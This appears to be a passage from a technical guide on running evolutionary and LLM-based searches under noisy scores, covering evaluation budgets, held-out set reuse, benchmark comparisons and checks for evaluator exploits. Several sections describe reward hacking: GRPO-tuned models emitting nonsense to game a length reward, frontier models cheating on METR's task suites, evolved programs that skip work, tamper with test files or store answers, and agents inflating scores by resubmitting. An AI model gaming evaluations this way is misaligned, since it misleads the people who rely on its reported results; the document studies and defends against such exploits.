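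The same 20 scores show how much apparent progress luck can produce. With a standard error of 2.05 points, the best of 20 copies of one program scores about 3.8 points above its true accuracy on average. If the best of a search's first 20 candidates, each scored on its own questions, shows a smaller gain than that, the search has done no better than scoring the unchanged program 20 times would on average. An agent that may resubmit freely can also gain those points deliberately by submitting the same program repeatedly.

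Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the candidates' scores gives an estimate of σv². Suppose the scores of 200 candidates, each tested on its own 500 questions, have a standard deviation of 2.28 points, or a variance of 5.2. Noise accounts for 4.2 of that, which leaves 1.0 for real differences. On average, about 19% of a candidate's lead over the mean is real. If the mean is 70% and the best score is 76.3%, the winner's expected true accuracy is about 71.2%.

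Twenty repeats are too few for this subtraction to be reliable here. The standard error of the estimated noise variance is about a third of the variance itself, or 1.4, which is more than the 1.0 left for real differences. For accuracy on independent questions, the designer can calculate the sampling noise as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. Timings and judge ratings have no such formula, so they need more repeats when the candidates are close together.

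The starting program's scores may also vary less than those of the candidates that evolve from it. Rescoring a few of the leaders shows whether their scores vary more. The designer should calculate each leader's average and spread from the new scores alone, because the leader was selected for its original score.

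## Spending evaluations when scores are noisy

A search with a fixed budget can score many candidates once, or fewer candidates several times each. Scoring more candidates makes it likelier that a very good one is among them, but leaves fewer evaluations per candidate to identify it. If two candidates' true values differ by 1 point and the noise in each evaluation has a standard deviation of 2 points, one evaluation each picks the better candidate about 64% of the time. Sixteen evaluations each raise this to about 92%, and reaching 95% takes 22.

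The mean of n evaluations has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the noise in one evaluation, so one candidate's lead over another has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For the better candidate to come out ahead 95% of the time, the true difference δ has to be 1.645 times as large as that. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 5.4 × (σ/δ)²

Halving the difference quadruples the cost, so two candidates half a point apart need 87 evaluations each.

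### The same number for every candidate

Fixed resampling is the simplest method. The designer chooses n, runs every candidate n times with new seeds and newly drawn questions, and selects candidates by their average scores. The table shows the expected true value of the top scorer after 1,000 total evaluations, assuming the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

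| Candidates | Evaluations each | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.90 | 1.45 |
| 500 | 2 | 2.86 | 1.75 |
| 250 | 4 | 2.73 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.48 | 2.12 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.24 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.54 | 1.51 |

With little noise, every repeat evaluation is wasted. With noise of 2, the best split is about ten evaluations per candidate. That is far too few to distinguish two candidates one point apart with 95% confidence, but a search doesn't need to get every comparison right, and mixing up two good candidates does little harm.

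The table does not include the budget spent on producing candidates. If one call to a language model uses as much of the budget as ten evaluations, the same total covers 91 candidates evaluated once each or 71 evaluated four times each. Even with noise of only 0.5, the four-evaluation plan now does slightly better, at 2.3 against 2.2.

A finer-grained score can save more evaluations than repetition does. Some methods of tuning a language model need about 30 trial copies per step, while others need only one. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han) attributes most of this difference to how the reward is designed and scaled. When each answer is scored only pass or fail, two copies often tie, which gives the search no direction. Ties are rare when the reward is based on the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

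### More for the close contenders

Fixed resampling evaluates hopeless candidates as many times as close ones. Adaptive resampling avoids this. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) describes a common version, in which the search scores two candidates a few times and keeps re-evaluating them until the difference between them is statistically significant.

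The stopping rule has to allow for repeated looks at the data. Someone who applies an ordinary 5% significance test ten times as the data accumulate will declare a difference between two equal candidates about 19% of the time. One rule that allows for repeated looks evaluates both candidates once per round, adds the difference in their scores to a running total, and stops when either is 10 points ahead. With noise of 2 and a true difference of 1 point, this rule picks the better candidate about 95% of the time and takes 10 or 11 evaluations each on average, half of what the fixed plan needs. The average is about four for candidates 3 points apart and about 17 for equal ones, where it doesn't matter which one wins. A cap on the number of rounds keeps rare long contests from using up the budget.

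Racing extends the idea to a whole population:

1. Evaluate every surviving candidate once more, all with the same new seed or question.
2. Drop each candidate that trails the leader by more than noise can plausibly explain.
3. Repeat until one candidate is left or the budget runs out.

The search drops weak candidates after a few rounds, so most of the evaluation budget goes to the strong ones. When there are many candidates, it has to require stronger evidence before dropping one, because each comparison is another chance to lose the best candidate through bad luck.

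Successive halving replaces the statistical test with a schedule. For example, it scores 64 candidates once each and keeps the better half. It scores those 32 twice more, keeps the better 16, and continues with four, eight, 16 and 32 further evaluations per remaining candidate. Each of the six rounds uses 64 evaluations, for a total of 384. The two finalists get 63 evaluations each, compared with six per candidate under an equal split. The budget is known in advance, and no one has to estimate the noise.

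The opening round is the weak point because it scores each candidate only once. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the best of the 64 has about a 12% chance of falling in the lower half. Evaluating each candidate four times in that round reduces the chance to under 2%. Designers also often save computation in early rounds by using easier tests or shorter training runs, which introduces a different error. A candidate that starts slowly but finishes well will lose such a round no matter how many times the search repeats it.

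### Shared random seeds

Testing candidates with the same random seeds, simulated weather or order of training data makes their ranking depend less on luck, just as using the same test questions does, because the luck they share cancels out of the difference between their scores. If the correlation between two candidates' noise is ρ, the variance of the difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the first example needs six evaluations instead of 22.

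The saving depends on the seed having the same effect on both candidates. Suppose the simulator and the candidate share one random number generator, and candidate A draws one more number than candidate B at the start. The two candidates then face different conditions, and the correlation between their scores can vanish. Giving each source of randomness its own generator prevents this.

As with test questions, drawing new seeds each generation is safer. But a parent's old score then comes from different seeds than its child's score, so the search has to evaluate the parent again to make the two comparable.

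### Margins and larger populations

Most edits to a good program make it worse, which affects how accurate a comparison needs to be. Suppose 5 of 100 children are 1 point better than their parent and the other 95 are 1 point worse, and scores have noise of 2 points. The search rescores the parent for each comparison and accepts any child that outscores it by at least a set margin.

| Evaluations each | Required lead | Better children accepted | Worse children accepted |
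|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 34 |
| 1 | 3 points | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 1 point | 2.5 | 0.2 |

Sixteen evaluations make each comparison 92% accurate, yet the search still accepts more worse children than better ones. It makes progress only when it uses both repeated evaluations and a margin. The margin makes the search reject half of the real improvements, and in late stages, when improvements are smaller than the margin, the search will reject nearly all of them. A designer who uses a margin should lower it as the gains shrink, and run more evaluations to make that safe.

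A larger population also protects good candidates. If the search keeps 20 parents and each new child can replace only the lowest scorer, a good candidate usually survives one bad evaluation, because the search can remove it only if it scores below the other 19. The drawback is that mediocre parents produce many of the children.

Proofs show how much of each remedy is enough on OneMax, a simple problem where the goal is a string of n ones and a string's score is the number of ones it contains. The noise flips one randomly chosen bit before every evaluation. According to Qian and colleagues, earlier work had proved that any of four changes lets a simple search solve this problem efficiently: averaging three evaluations, requiring a lead of 1, keeping at least 12 log(15n) parents, or producing at least 24n log n children per generation. For a string of 100 bits, with natural logarithms, the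 last two mean 88 parents or about 11,000 children. The proofs show that these sizes are enough but don't show that smaller ones fail, so they are poor guides to the size a real search needs.

### When more evaluations make things worse

A larger sample can hurt a search, even leaving aside the extra evaluations it uses. Qian and colleagues proved this on LeadingOnes, the problem in Antipov and Doerr's study, where a string's score is the number of ones before its first zero. Their search keeps one parent, flips each bit with probability 1/n to make a child, and evaluates both afresh before each comparison. As before, the noise flips exactly one random bit in every evaluation.

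With a single evaluation per string, the expected running time is exponential in the string length n, which makes the search impractical for long strings. If the search averages 4n⁴ log n / 15 evaluations per string, the expected running time becomes polynomial in n. With n⁵ evaluations or more, it is exponential again.

A ten-bit string shows why. When the noise flips one bit of the perfect string, the score falls to between 0 and 9, depending on which bit is flipped, and averages 4.5. If a string's only error is in the last bit, the noise corrects it one time in ten and the string scores 10, so its average is 4.6. A search that averages enough evaluations will therefore reject the perfect string in favour of the flawed one. A single score has a standard deviation of about 3, so with few evaluations the search can't reliably detect the difference of 0.1 and accepts the perfect string about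 half the time. The useful sample size is large enough to rank most other pairs of strings correctly but too small to detect this reversal reliably.

The reversal remains after any number of repeats, as the gain from an exploit does, so it isn't noise. In the ordinary case, the noise is added to the true score and averages zero. Qian and colleagues cite a result by Akimoto and colleagues that a large enough sample then makes the search behave as if there were no noise. Before spending evaluations on many repeats, a designer can therefore check that the evaluator gives a better average to a candidate known to be better.

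The same paper constructs other noisy versions of OneMax on which no fixed sample size works. Keeping several parents solves the problem on one, and producing several children solves it on another. On a third, neither a fixed sample size nor a population helps, but adaptive sampling reduces the running time exponentially. The constructions are artificial, and they prove only that no single remedy is always best.

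### Whether to score the parent again

Antipov and Doerr proved that, with noisy scores, a search with one parent on LeadingOnes does better without rescoring its parent. The usual advice is to rescore the parent whenever a child challenges it, so that one lucky score can't block progress for the rest of the run. They found little rigorous support for this concern. The two proofs they found were both about an algorithm modelled on ant colonies, which essentially cannot find shortest routes without fresh evaluations when travel times are random.

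Their theorem covers noise that flips one random bit with probability q in each evaluation, and a search that flips exactly one bit to make each child. If the search never rescores the parent, it finds the perfect string in an expected number of steps of at most

(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q))

For n = 100 bits, the bound is 10,000 steps without noise, about 13,600 when one evaluation in ten is wrong, and 60,000 when half are wrong. If the search does rescore its parent, earlier work shows that the running time stays polynomial only while q, the probability that an evaluation is wrong, is at most of the order of log n / n². For 100 bits, that is roughly one in 2,000.

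In the experiments, rescoring the parent failed even when there was little noise. On strings of 512 bits, with an average of one flipped bit in 512 evaluations, the search that rescored its parent never found the perfect string within the time limit, and its best strings averaged 59% of the maximum. The search that kept old scores took about as long as it would have without noise.

Rare errors do so much damage on LeadingOnes because a single wrong bit can remove most of the score. If noise flips the tenth bit of a string that begins with 400 ones, the measured score drops to 9. Almost any child then looks better than the parent, and the search gives up hundreds of correct bits by accepting one. A search that rescores its parent thousands of times will eventually meet such an error, which it would avoid by keeping the parent's stored score.

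In these theoretical searches, rescoring discards information by replacing the parent's old score. A search can instead average all the scores a parent has received. After nine good evaluations, one disastrous result moves the average by only a tenth of its error, and a lucky first score loses weight with each repeat. Rare large errors occur in searches over programs, for example when a busy machine makes a correct program time out. Rerunning timeouts, or taking the median of three runs, handles these errors with less computation than rescoring every parent.

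Real searches may lack the easy improvements that LeadingOnes always offers, so it is doubtful how far these proofs apply. The results also describe growth as strings get longer, whereas a search that uses a language model may score only a few hundred candidates. On 100 bits, the "good" sample size in Qian and colleagues' theorem is about 120 million evaluations per candidate. In such searches, averaging still makes a biased evaluator's rankings more consistent, and rescoring a good parent can still cause the search to discard it.

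### Scoring a neighbourhood of parameters

One family of methods spreads its evaluations over near-copies of a candidate instead of repeating the candidate itself. Evolution strategies (ES) change the numerical parameters of a model. From a parent with parameters θ, the method makes N copies with parameters θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a random vector and σ now stands for the size of the change. It scores the copies and moves the parent:

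new θ = θ + (α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Zᵢ is the score of copy i in standard deviations above or below the average, and α sets the step size. The parent moves towards the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly, and no copy becomes the next parent.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to tune language models with billions of parameters, with only 30 copies per step. They claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. They argue that ES optimises the average reward over a neighbourhood of parameters, and that a hacked solution usually has poor solutions around it. Suppose an honest model and all its neighbours earn 0.8. A hacked model earns 1.0, as do the 30% of its neighbours that still perform the hack, but the rest earn 0.2. The hacked neighbourhood averages 0.44, so ES favours the honest model. If 90%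 of the neighbours kept the hack, the average would be 0.92 and ES would favour the hacked model.

In a small test, the researchers tuned one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to give short answers, using a reward that measured only length. They trained it on two prompts, one of them "Solve: 3 + 5 =", and evaluated it on eight others, with four runs per setting. They compared ES with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. When GRPO had little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, it sometimes learned to answer with a few nonsensical symbols. ES never did this, even though it had no such penalty, at similar rewards of 0.89 and 0.92 in its two best settings.

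A slightly stronger penalty also stopped GRPO from hacking, and its reward was then 0.91. On this task, ES saved the search for the right penalty. The test also can't confirm the explanation about neighbourhoods, because the two methods generate answers differently. GRPO samples each word at random, so it can produce a strange symbol by chance and reinforce it, while the ES copies always gave their most probable answer. Qiu and colleagues themselves mention this difference as a reason why reinforcement learning hacks more. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* still lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the method's advantages in the abstract of its 2026 ICML version.

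In the comments on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the paper, readers challenged the argument. One commenter noted that if σ is very small, ES estimates the same gradient as reinforcement learning and should end up with the same behaviour. A larger σ favours broad regions of good reward, but the commenter saw no reason why hacks in general should be more fragile than legitimate solutions. Another argued that a single hacked copy with an enormous reward would pull the parent towards it.

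The update rule shows how strong that pull would be. If one of 30 copies hacks and the others all score the same, the hacked copy has Z = √29, or about 5.4, however large its reward, and the others have about −0.19 each. The parent moves almost straight towards the hacked copy, but with the published settings (σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005) it covers only about 9% of the distance. After such a small step, the next 30 copies will probably miss a fragile hack, but the pull continues if the step makes hacking more likely among them. The claim therefore depends on how fragile hacks are, which one commenter proposed measuring by plotting the reward around hacked solutions.

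Later work from the same laboratory weakens the neighbourhood argument. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, tuned models on Sudoku and an arithmetic puzzle and found that for most of training nearly every copy scored worse than its parent, while the parent kept improving. Late in the Sudoku run, copies scored several standard deviations below the parent. So a sound solution can also have much worse neighbours, which means that poor neighbours alone are not enough to identify a hack.

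In the researchers' simplified model with d parameters, an update that combines N copies moves an average distance α in the useful direction, plus a random sideways distance of about α√((d − 1)/N). Combining 30 copies instead of using one keeps the useful movement and reduces the sideways movement by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. When the researchers moved the parent a small step towards the best copy alone, it improved more slowly, because this discards the information from the other 29 evaluations. Smaller random changes also did worse because noise hid the differences between the copies, even though some of them beat their parent.

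Other follow-up papers study the side effects of ES, not whether it resists reward hacking. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that GRPO scored slightly higher than ES on most tasks. When they kept training a model with ES after it had stopped improving on an arithmetic puzzle, it lost about 10% of its best accuracy on an unrelated common-sense test, while the GRPO model stayed stable. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, attribute such losses to overfitting on small training sets and report that other abilities remain largely intact under suitable settings. The only evidence so far that ES resists reward hacking is one small experiment by the researchers who proposed the method.

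### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on σ/δ, the noise in one evaluation divided by the smallest improvement worth finding, and on whether evaluating a candidate takes more resources than writing a new one. The designer can estimate σ by scoring an unchanged candidate repeatedly, but has to choose δ. Every row of the table should include shared seeds because they add almost no work.

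| σ/δ | Evaluations are cheap | Evaluations are expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Score each candidate once or twice | Score each once and spend the rest on more candidates |
| 0.5 to 2 | Score every candidate up to 5.4(σ/δ)² times | Score each once or a few times, then use racing or halving on the leaders |
| Above 2 | Resample heavily and require a margin | Reduce the noise or try larger changes before searching further |

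At σ/δ = 5, a reliable comparison takes 135 evaluations of each candidate. If each evaluation is an hour of training, one comparison takes 270 hours, and no way of dividing the budget will make a search for improvements that small practical. Using shared seeds with a correlation of 0.75 would reduce the time to 68 hours, and also looking only for improvements twice as large would reduce it to about 17.

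The search should score a parent by the average of all its evaluations and re-evaluate it only when a child comes close to beating that average or progress has stopped. Under any plan, the winner's average will still be somewhat too high, so part of the evaluation budget must be reserved for a final test on new data.

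## Confirming the winner on data the search has not used

To learn how good the winner is, the designer needs a score that played no part in choosing it. This takes three separate sets of data. The search selects candidates by their scores on the search set. When the search stops, the designer scores a few finalists on a validation set and picks the best. The designer then scores that one candidate on the test set and does not use the result to choose anything.

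In the earlier example of 200 programs with a true accuracy of 70%, the top search score averaged 75.6%. If the designer rescores the top five on 500 new questions each, the highest new score averages about 72.4%, which is still too high because it is the best of five. On the test set, the chosen program averages 70%. A test of 500 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, and reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 8,000 questions.

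A data set's role depends on how people use its scores. If the designer switches to the runner-up because the winner's test score is disappointing, the test set has become a second validation set. The same happens if the designer reads the test score, rewrites the prompt and runs the search again.

### How a held-out set wears out

Scoring many candidates on one held-out set is fairly safe if the list of candidates is fixed beforehand. For k candidates and n questions, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 4,000 questions, a designer can score 9,000 such candidates and be 95% sure that every score is within 4 percentage points of its true value. This bound no longer holds when earlier scores influence later candidates, as they do in any evolutionary search.

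*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how quickly repeated scoring on the same questions can inflate a score. The attacker submits random answer sheets for a set of yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, keeps the sheets that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote on each question. With 4,000 questions, the average sheet kept is right about 50.6% of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. After 500 random sheets, the vote scores about 58% on those questions and about 50% on any others.

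An honest analyst can get a similar result by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates this with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. It scored over 63% on both sets. The held-out score could not confirm the training score, because the analyst had also used the held-out set to choose the attributes. The same problem arises in a program search that keeps an edit only if it also improves the held-out score.

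### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the designer and the held-out data. It works for any score that is an average of per-question results between 0 and 1. The designer sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B, and Thresholdout then handles each candidate as follows:

1. If the budget is zero, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the candidate's average on the search set and on the held-out set.
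3. If the two averages differ by less than T plus a random amount, return the search-set average.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus random noise, and reduce the budget by one.

Suppose T is 4 points. If a candidate averages 74% on the search set and 72% on the held-out set, the designer usually gets the answer 74% and learns only that the gap is small. If a candidate averages 77% on the search set and 70% on the held-out set, the designer usually gets an answer near 70%, which uses one unit of the budget. The noise hides the effect of any single held-out question. The technique comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's record.

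The guarantee covers m candidates, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the candidate's true average, as long as fewer than B candidates have had search scores more than τ/2 from the truth. The held-out set needs a number of questions of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The number of candidates can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number with misleading search scores has to stay below roughly the square of that size.

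The constants in the proof are very large. For 1,000 candidates, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 4 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 108 million held-out questions. Giving every candidate its own fresh test of the same accuracy would take about 3.3 million. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use. With looser settings and only 10,000 held-out examples, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in their simulation and still let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes were informative. This is encouraging, but the data were synthetic and the theorem does not cover the result.

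The top scorers of a noisy search can also use up the budget quickly, because their search scores are usually inflated. If the inflation averages 5.6 points and T is 4, most queries will reduce the budget. The theorem also holds when another estimate replaces the search-set average, so a designer can shrink each score towards the mean, as described earlier, and submit the corrected score.

### The Ladder

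Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. It reports only the best result so far, and changes it only when a new candidate improves on it by a set margin η. It uses error rates, so lower is better:

1. Start with a reported error of infinity.
2. Compute the new candidate's error on the held-out set.
3. If this is lower than the reported error by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it.
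4. Otherwise, repeat the old figure.

Here is a sequence of six candidates with a margin of 1 point:

| Candidate | Held-out error | Has to be below | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.4% | no limit | 30% |
| B | 29.3% | 29% | 30% |
| C | 28.8% | 29% | 29% |
| D | 28.2% | 28% | 29% |
| E | 27.6% | 28% | 28% |
| F | 31.0% | 27% | 28% |

B is better than A on the held-out set and F is worse than E, but the designer sees an unchanged figure in both cases. This protects the held-out set but hides small real improvements. If the search had stopped after D, the designer would have had no reason to prefer D to C.

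With a margin of 1 point, the reported error can fall only about 100 times, so it reveals little about the held-out data however many candidates the designer submits. After t candidates, the probability that the reported error differs from the lowest true error among them by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4t/η) + 1)

If ε and η are both 5 points, about 50,000 questions are enough for 1,000 candidates at 95% confidence, and about 81,000 are enough for a million. The Ladder needs fewer questions than Thresholdout partly because it estimates only the best error so far, not the error of every candidate.

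A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the results. It compares the new candidate with the previous best question by question, calculates the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires a lead of more than s/√n, where n is the number of questions. Suppose two programs disagree on 50 of 500 questions, and the new one does better on 30 of them. The margin is then about 1.4 points, so the new program's lead of 2 points is large enough. The test is lenient, because a candidate that was no better would pass roughly 15% of the time, and Blum and Hardt describe it as mainly heuristic.

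Blum and Hardt tested this version of the Ladder against their own attack, using a leaderboard based on 4,000 labels. The attack strongly biased the scores of a standard leaderboard, which reports every result to five decimal places, but the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on the Kaggle platform, the two methods gave nearly the same ranking, and little overfitting had occurred. Blum and Hardt suggest that reused test sets sometimes remain reliable because people who check only whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

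### What both methods assume

Both guarantees assume that the held-out questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the tasks the candidate will face. Ten questions about one codebase therefore provide less evidence than ten questions about ten codebases. Both guarantees also assume that the designer and the search have no other access to the held-out answers.

A project should also use one Ladder for all its runs, including those the designer later abandoned. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A search with ten islands, each using a separate Ladder, is like a participant with ten accounts.

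Neither method protects against exploits, because the same evaluator scores the held-out questions. Both would confirm the score of the cache rule that kept every token. Fresh data reveals an exploit only if the new tests check something the old ones missed, as the second test suite did for many of GenProg's patches.

### The selection gap on MLE-bench

MLE-bench measures how well AI agents do in past Kaggle competitions. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) treated such agents as searches over candidate solutions. Their best combination of search method and editing tools raised the share of attempts that earned a medal from 39.6% to 47.7% on the benchmark's lite version. They also found that choosing the final solution by test score instead of the agent's own validation score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.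 Better selection could therefore have helped at least as much as the improved search. A method that doesn't use test scores can't achieve all of that gain, because the highest test score is partly due to luck.

In that work, the validation scores both guided the search and decided the final choice, and earlier agents did worse if they ran longer. Researchers had attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested this explanation on 30 of the competitions, with three runs of each. They split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for search scores and 10% for the final choice. The agents had no access to the labels in the last two parts, and a separate program computed every score.

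With this protocol, the agents' average position on the human leaderboard rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. When agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores, their average position stayed at about the 57th. The gap between the final choice and the best possible choice was about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also made the final choice using the search scores alone. Results on the test data still improved throughout the run, and differed only marginally from those when the unseen 10% was used to make the choice. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, the test results should have got worse. The researchers conclude that the earlier decline came from inconsistent evaluation, because lucky splits and faulty scoring code let poor solutions win. The evidence for this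 is good, but the protocol changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show which mattered most.

The finding may not carry over to searches that score many more candidates. On the most demanding tasks, an agent with one GPU may test only 1 to 20 solutions a day, so it has little opportunity to overfit. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computation. Some of the programming-contest searches described earlier did overfit their public tests.

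### Comparing the search with simple sampling

A good winner doesn't show that the search method was worth using. Asking the same language model for many independent programs and keeping the best might have done as well. A fair comparison needs several runs of each method, with the same budget for both.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) notes that researchers usually run a method once, or at most three times, for a fixed number of iterations, and rank methods on that single result. Reporting the best of several runs is fair only if the other runs also count towards the budget. Researchers can use a set of logged runs to calculate the average best score from a smaller number of runs. Suppose five runs end with scores of 60, 62, 64, 70 and 90. The better of two runs scores 76 on average across all ten possible pairs, so someone who runs the method twice should expect 76 rather than 90.

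The choice of measure also matters when there are few runs. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that, with three runs per task, a single run can change a method's gold-medal rate by 2 points, and that ranking by gold medals can reverse the order of methods. It therefore uses the average leaderboard percentile, which also reflects progress on tasks where no method wins a medal.

Searches that run the same number of iterations can use different amounts of computation. *Let the Barbarians In* gave each framework 100 iterations, but GEPA ran 6 to 11 evaluations per iteration, while OpenEvolve ran one full evaluation of each new program. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) instead measured usage in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. They analysed 600 runs, 40 for each of three evolutionary methods on each of five tasks,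 and compared them with 8,000 programs per task that the same model, GPT-5 mini, wrote from the task description alone.

Each evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and each independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. Evolution uses more tokens because its prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive. At typical values of 27,000 and 5,000 tokens, a budget of 27 million is enough for 1,000 evolved programs or 5,400 samples. At equal token budgets, evolution's lead over sampling was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and in one of those 12 sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem in geometry, evolution led by 23% to 28%.

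Removing exploits changed the results more than comparing methods at equal tokens did. On a scheduling task, one method appeared to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06, but its best program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. After the researchers excluded such programs, the factor was 1.02. With exploits removed, evolution's average advantage was 9% at equal numbers of programs and 7% at equal tokens.

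Two limits of the study favour sampling. The comparison stopped when the pool of samples ran out, at which point evolution had used only about a fifth of its logged tokens and was still improving. The result also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the tasks, evolution's average advantage at equal tokens was 30%, and on one task it was more than 50%. Before starting a long search, a designer can run a modest batch of samples on the same task with the same model.

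Tokens are the right unit when the language model accounts for most of the cost. When candidates have to train models, GPU time matters more. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared an evolutionary search with agents that started afresh on every attempt, giving each approach eight GPUs. After 72 hours, the evolutionary search had reached the 76th percentile and the independent attempts the 65th. A simple search may still be enough. *FML-bench* (2026), which compares six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, found that an agent that always builds on its best solution so far did nearly as well as the best tree search.

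When scores are noisy, a comparison between sampling and another search method should use the winners' test scores. With the same budget, sampling evaluates several times as many candidates, so luck inflates its best search score more.

### What to report about a winner

The table lists what a report of a winning candidate should contain, with invented figures for a search that scored 1,000 programs.

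| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Score on each data set | Search 76.3% (500 questions), validation 73.0% (2,000), test 71.8% (8,000; 95% interval 70.8% to 72.8%) |
| Starting program on the same test | 70.1%, so the winner leads by 1.7 points (95% interval 1.0 to 2.4) |
| How the winner was chosen | Ten finalists from 1,000 programs; highest validation score |
| Earlier uses of the test set | None, including in abandoned runs |
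| All independent runs | Five runs, whose winners scored 71.8%, 71.0%, 70.9%, 70.4% and 70.2% on the test |
| Sampling at equal cost | 27 million tokens each; best of 5,400 samples, chosen the same way, scored 71.2% on the test |
| Material for checking | Winning program, evaluator code, data splits, random seeds and the checks made for exploits |

If the test set has already influenced a choice, the designer should collect new test data or state that the score is probably too high.

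## Finding candidates that exploit the evaluator

An exploit will keep its score on fresh data if the same evaluator computes it, so a search also needs checks designed only to find exploits. Running them in order of the compute and labor they require lets the early ones remove crude exploits before a model or a person reads any code.

### Scores that no valid candidate can reach

The cheapest check compares each score with a proven limit. In the circle-packing problem, the 26 circles lie inside a square of area 1 without overlapping, so their areas add up to at most 1:

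π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. Therefore

(r₁ + … + r₂₆)² ≤ 26 × (r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 26/π

The sum of the radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88, so any higher score comes from an exploit or a bug. Limiting each circle's radius separately gives a much looser bound of 13.

The best known packings score about 2.636, so an exploit that scores 2.7 would pass this check and look like a new record. Equal circles can cover at most 90.7% of a plane, which would lower the limit to 2.74. But that limit might reject a real discovery, because circles of different sizes can fill space more densely. Automatic rejection therefore needs a proven limit, but beating a published record is enough reason to inspect a candidate.

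An evaluator that tolerates rounding errors can also let very small exploits through. Ishibashi and colleagues' best valid scores with two different models were 2.63599 and 2.63598. If an evaluator ignored overlaps and wall crossings of up to a millionth, a program could make every radius half a millionth too large and gain 0.000013, enough to reverse the order of those two scores. The evaluator can prevent this by subtracting the whole tolerance from each radius before adding up the radii.

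### Sudden jumps

A search already logs the scores of parents and children, so checking for unusually large gains takes almost no extra work. In the long memory-compression run described earlier, dropping the slice raised the top score from 90.7 to 95.6, when legitimate edits were producing much smaller gains.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that inspecting only high-scoring candidates can miss many attempts to cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, inspected runs with unusually high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It found cheating in three groups of tasks and then examined every run in those groups. This uncovered far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left the score low. A failed attempt does little immediate harm to a search, but a later edit to the candidate may make it work.

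Jumps in score also don't help when the maximum score is low. Many tasks in HCAST, another of METR's test sets, are scored only as pass or fail, so a successful cheat scores the same as a correct solution. For HCAST, METR had a second model read the outputs. Both methods produced a very high rate of false alarms, so a jump justifies reading a program but not rejecting it.

### Edited files and changed inputs

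The evaluator can detect tampering by computing a hash, a short value derived from a file's contents, for each test file before a candidate runs and comparing it with the file's hash afterwards. This takes milliseconds and identifies candidates that changed the files, even if the evaluator restores them before every run.

Running a candidate on changed inputs takes longer but can expose stored answers. The designer doesn't always need to know the right output to spot a wrong one. For example, the median function from the program-repair example returned 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2). The two inputs contain the same numbers, so at least one output must be wrong.

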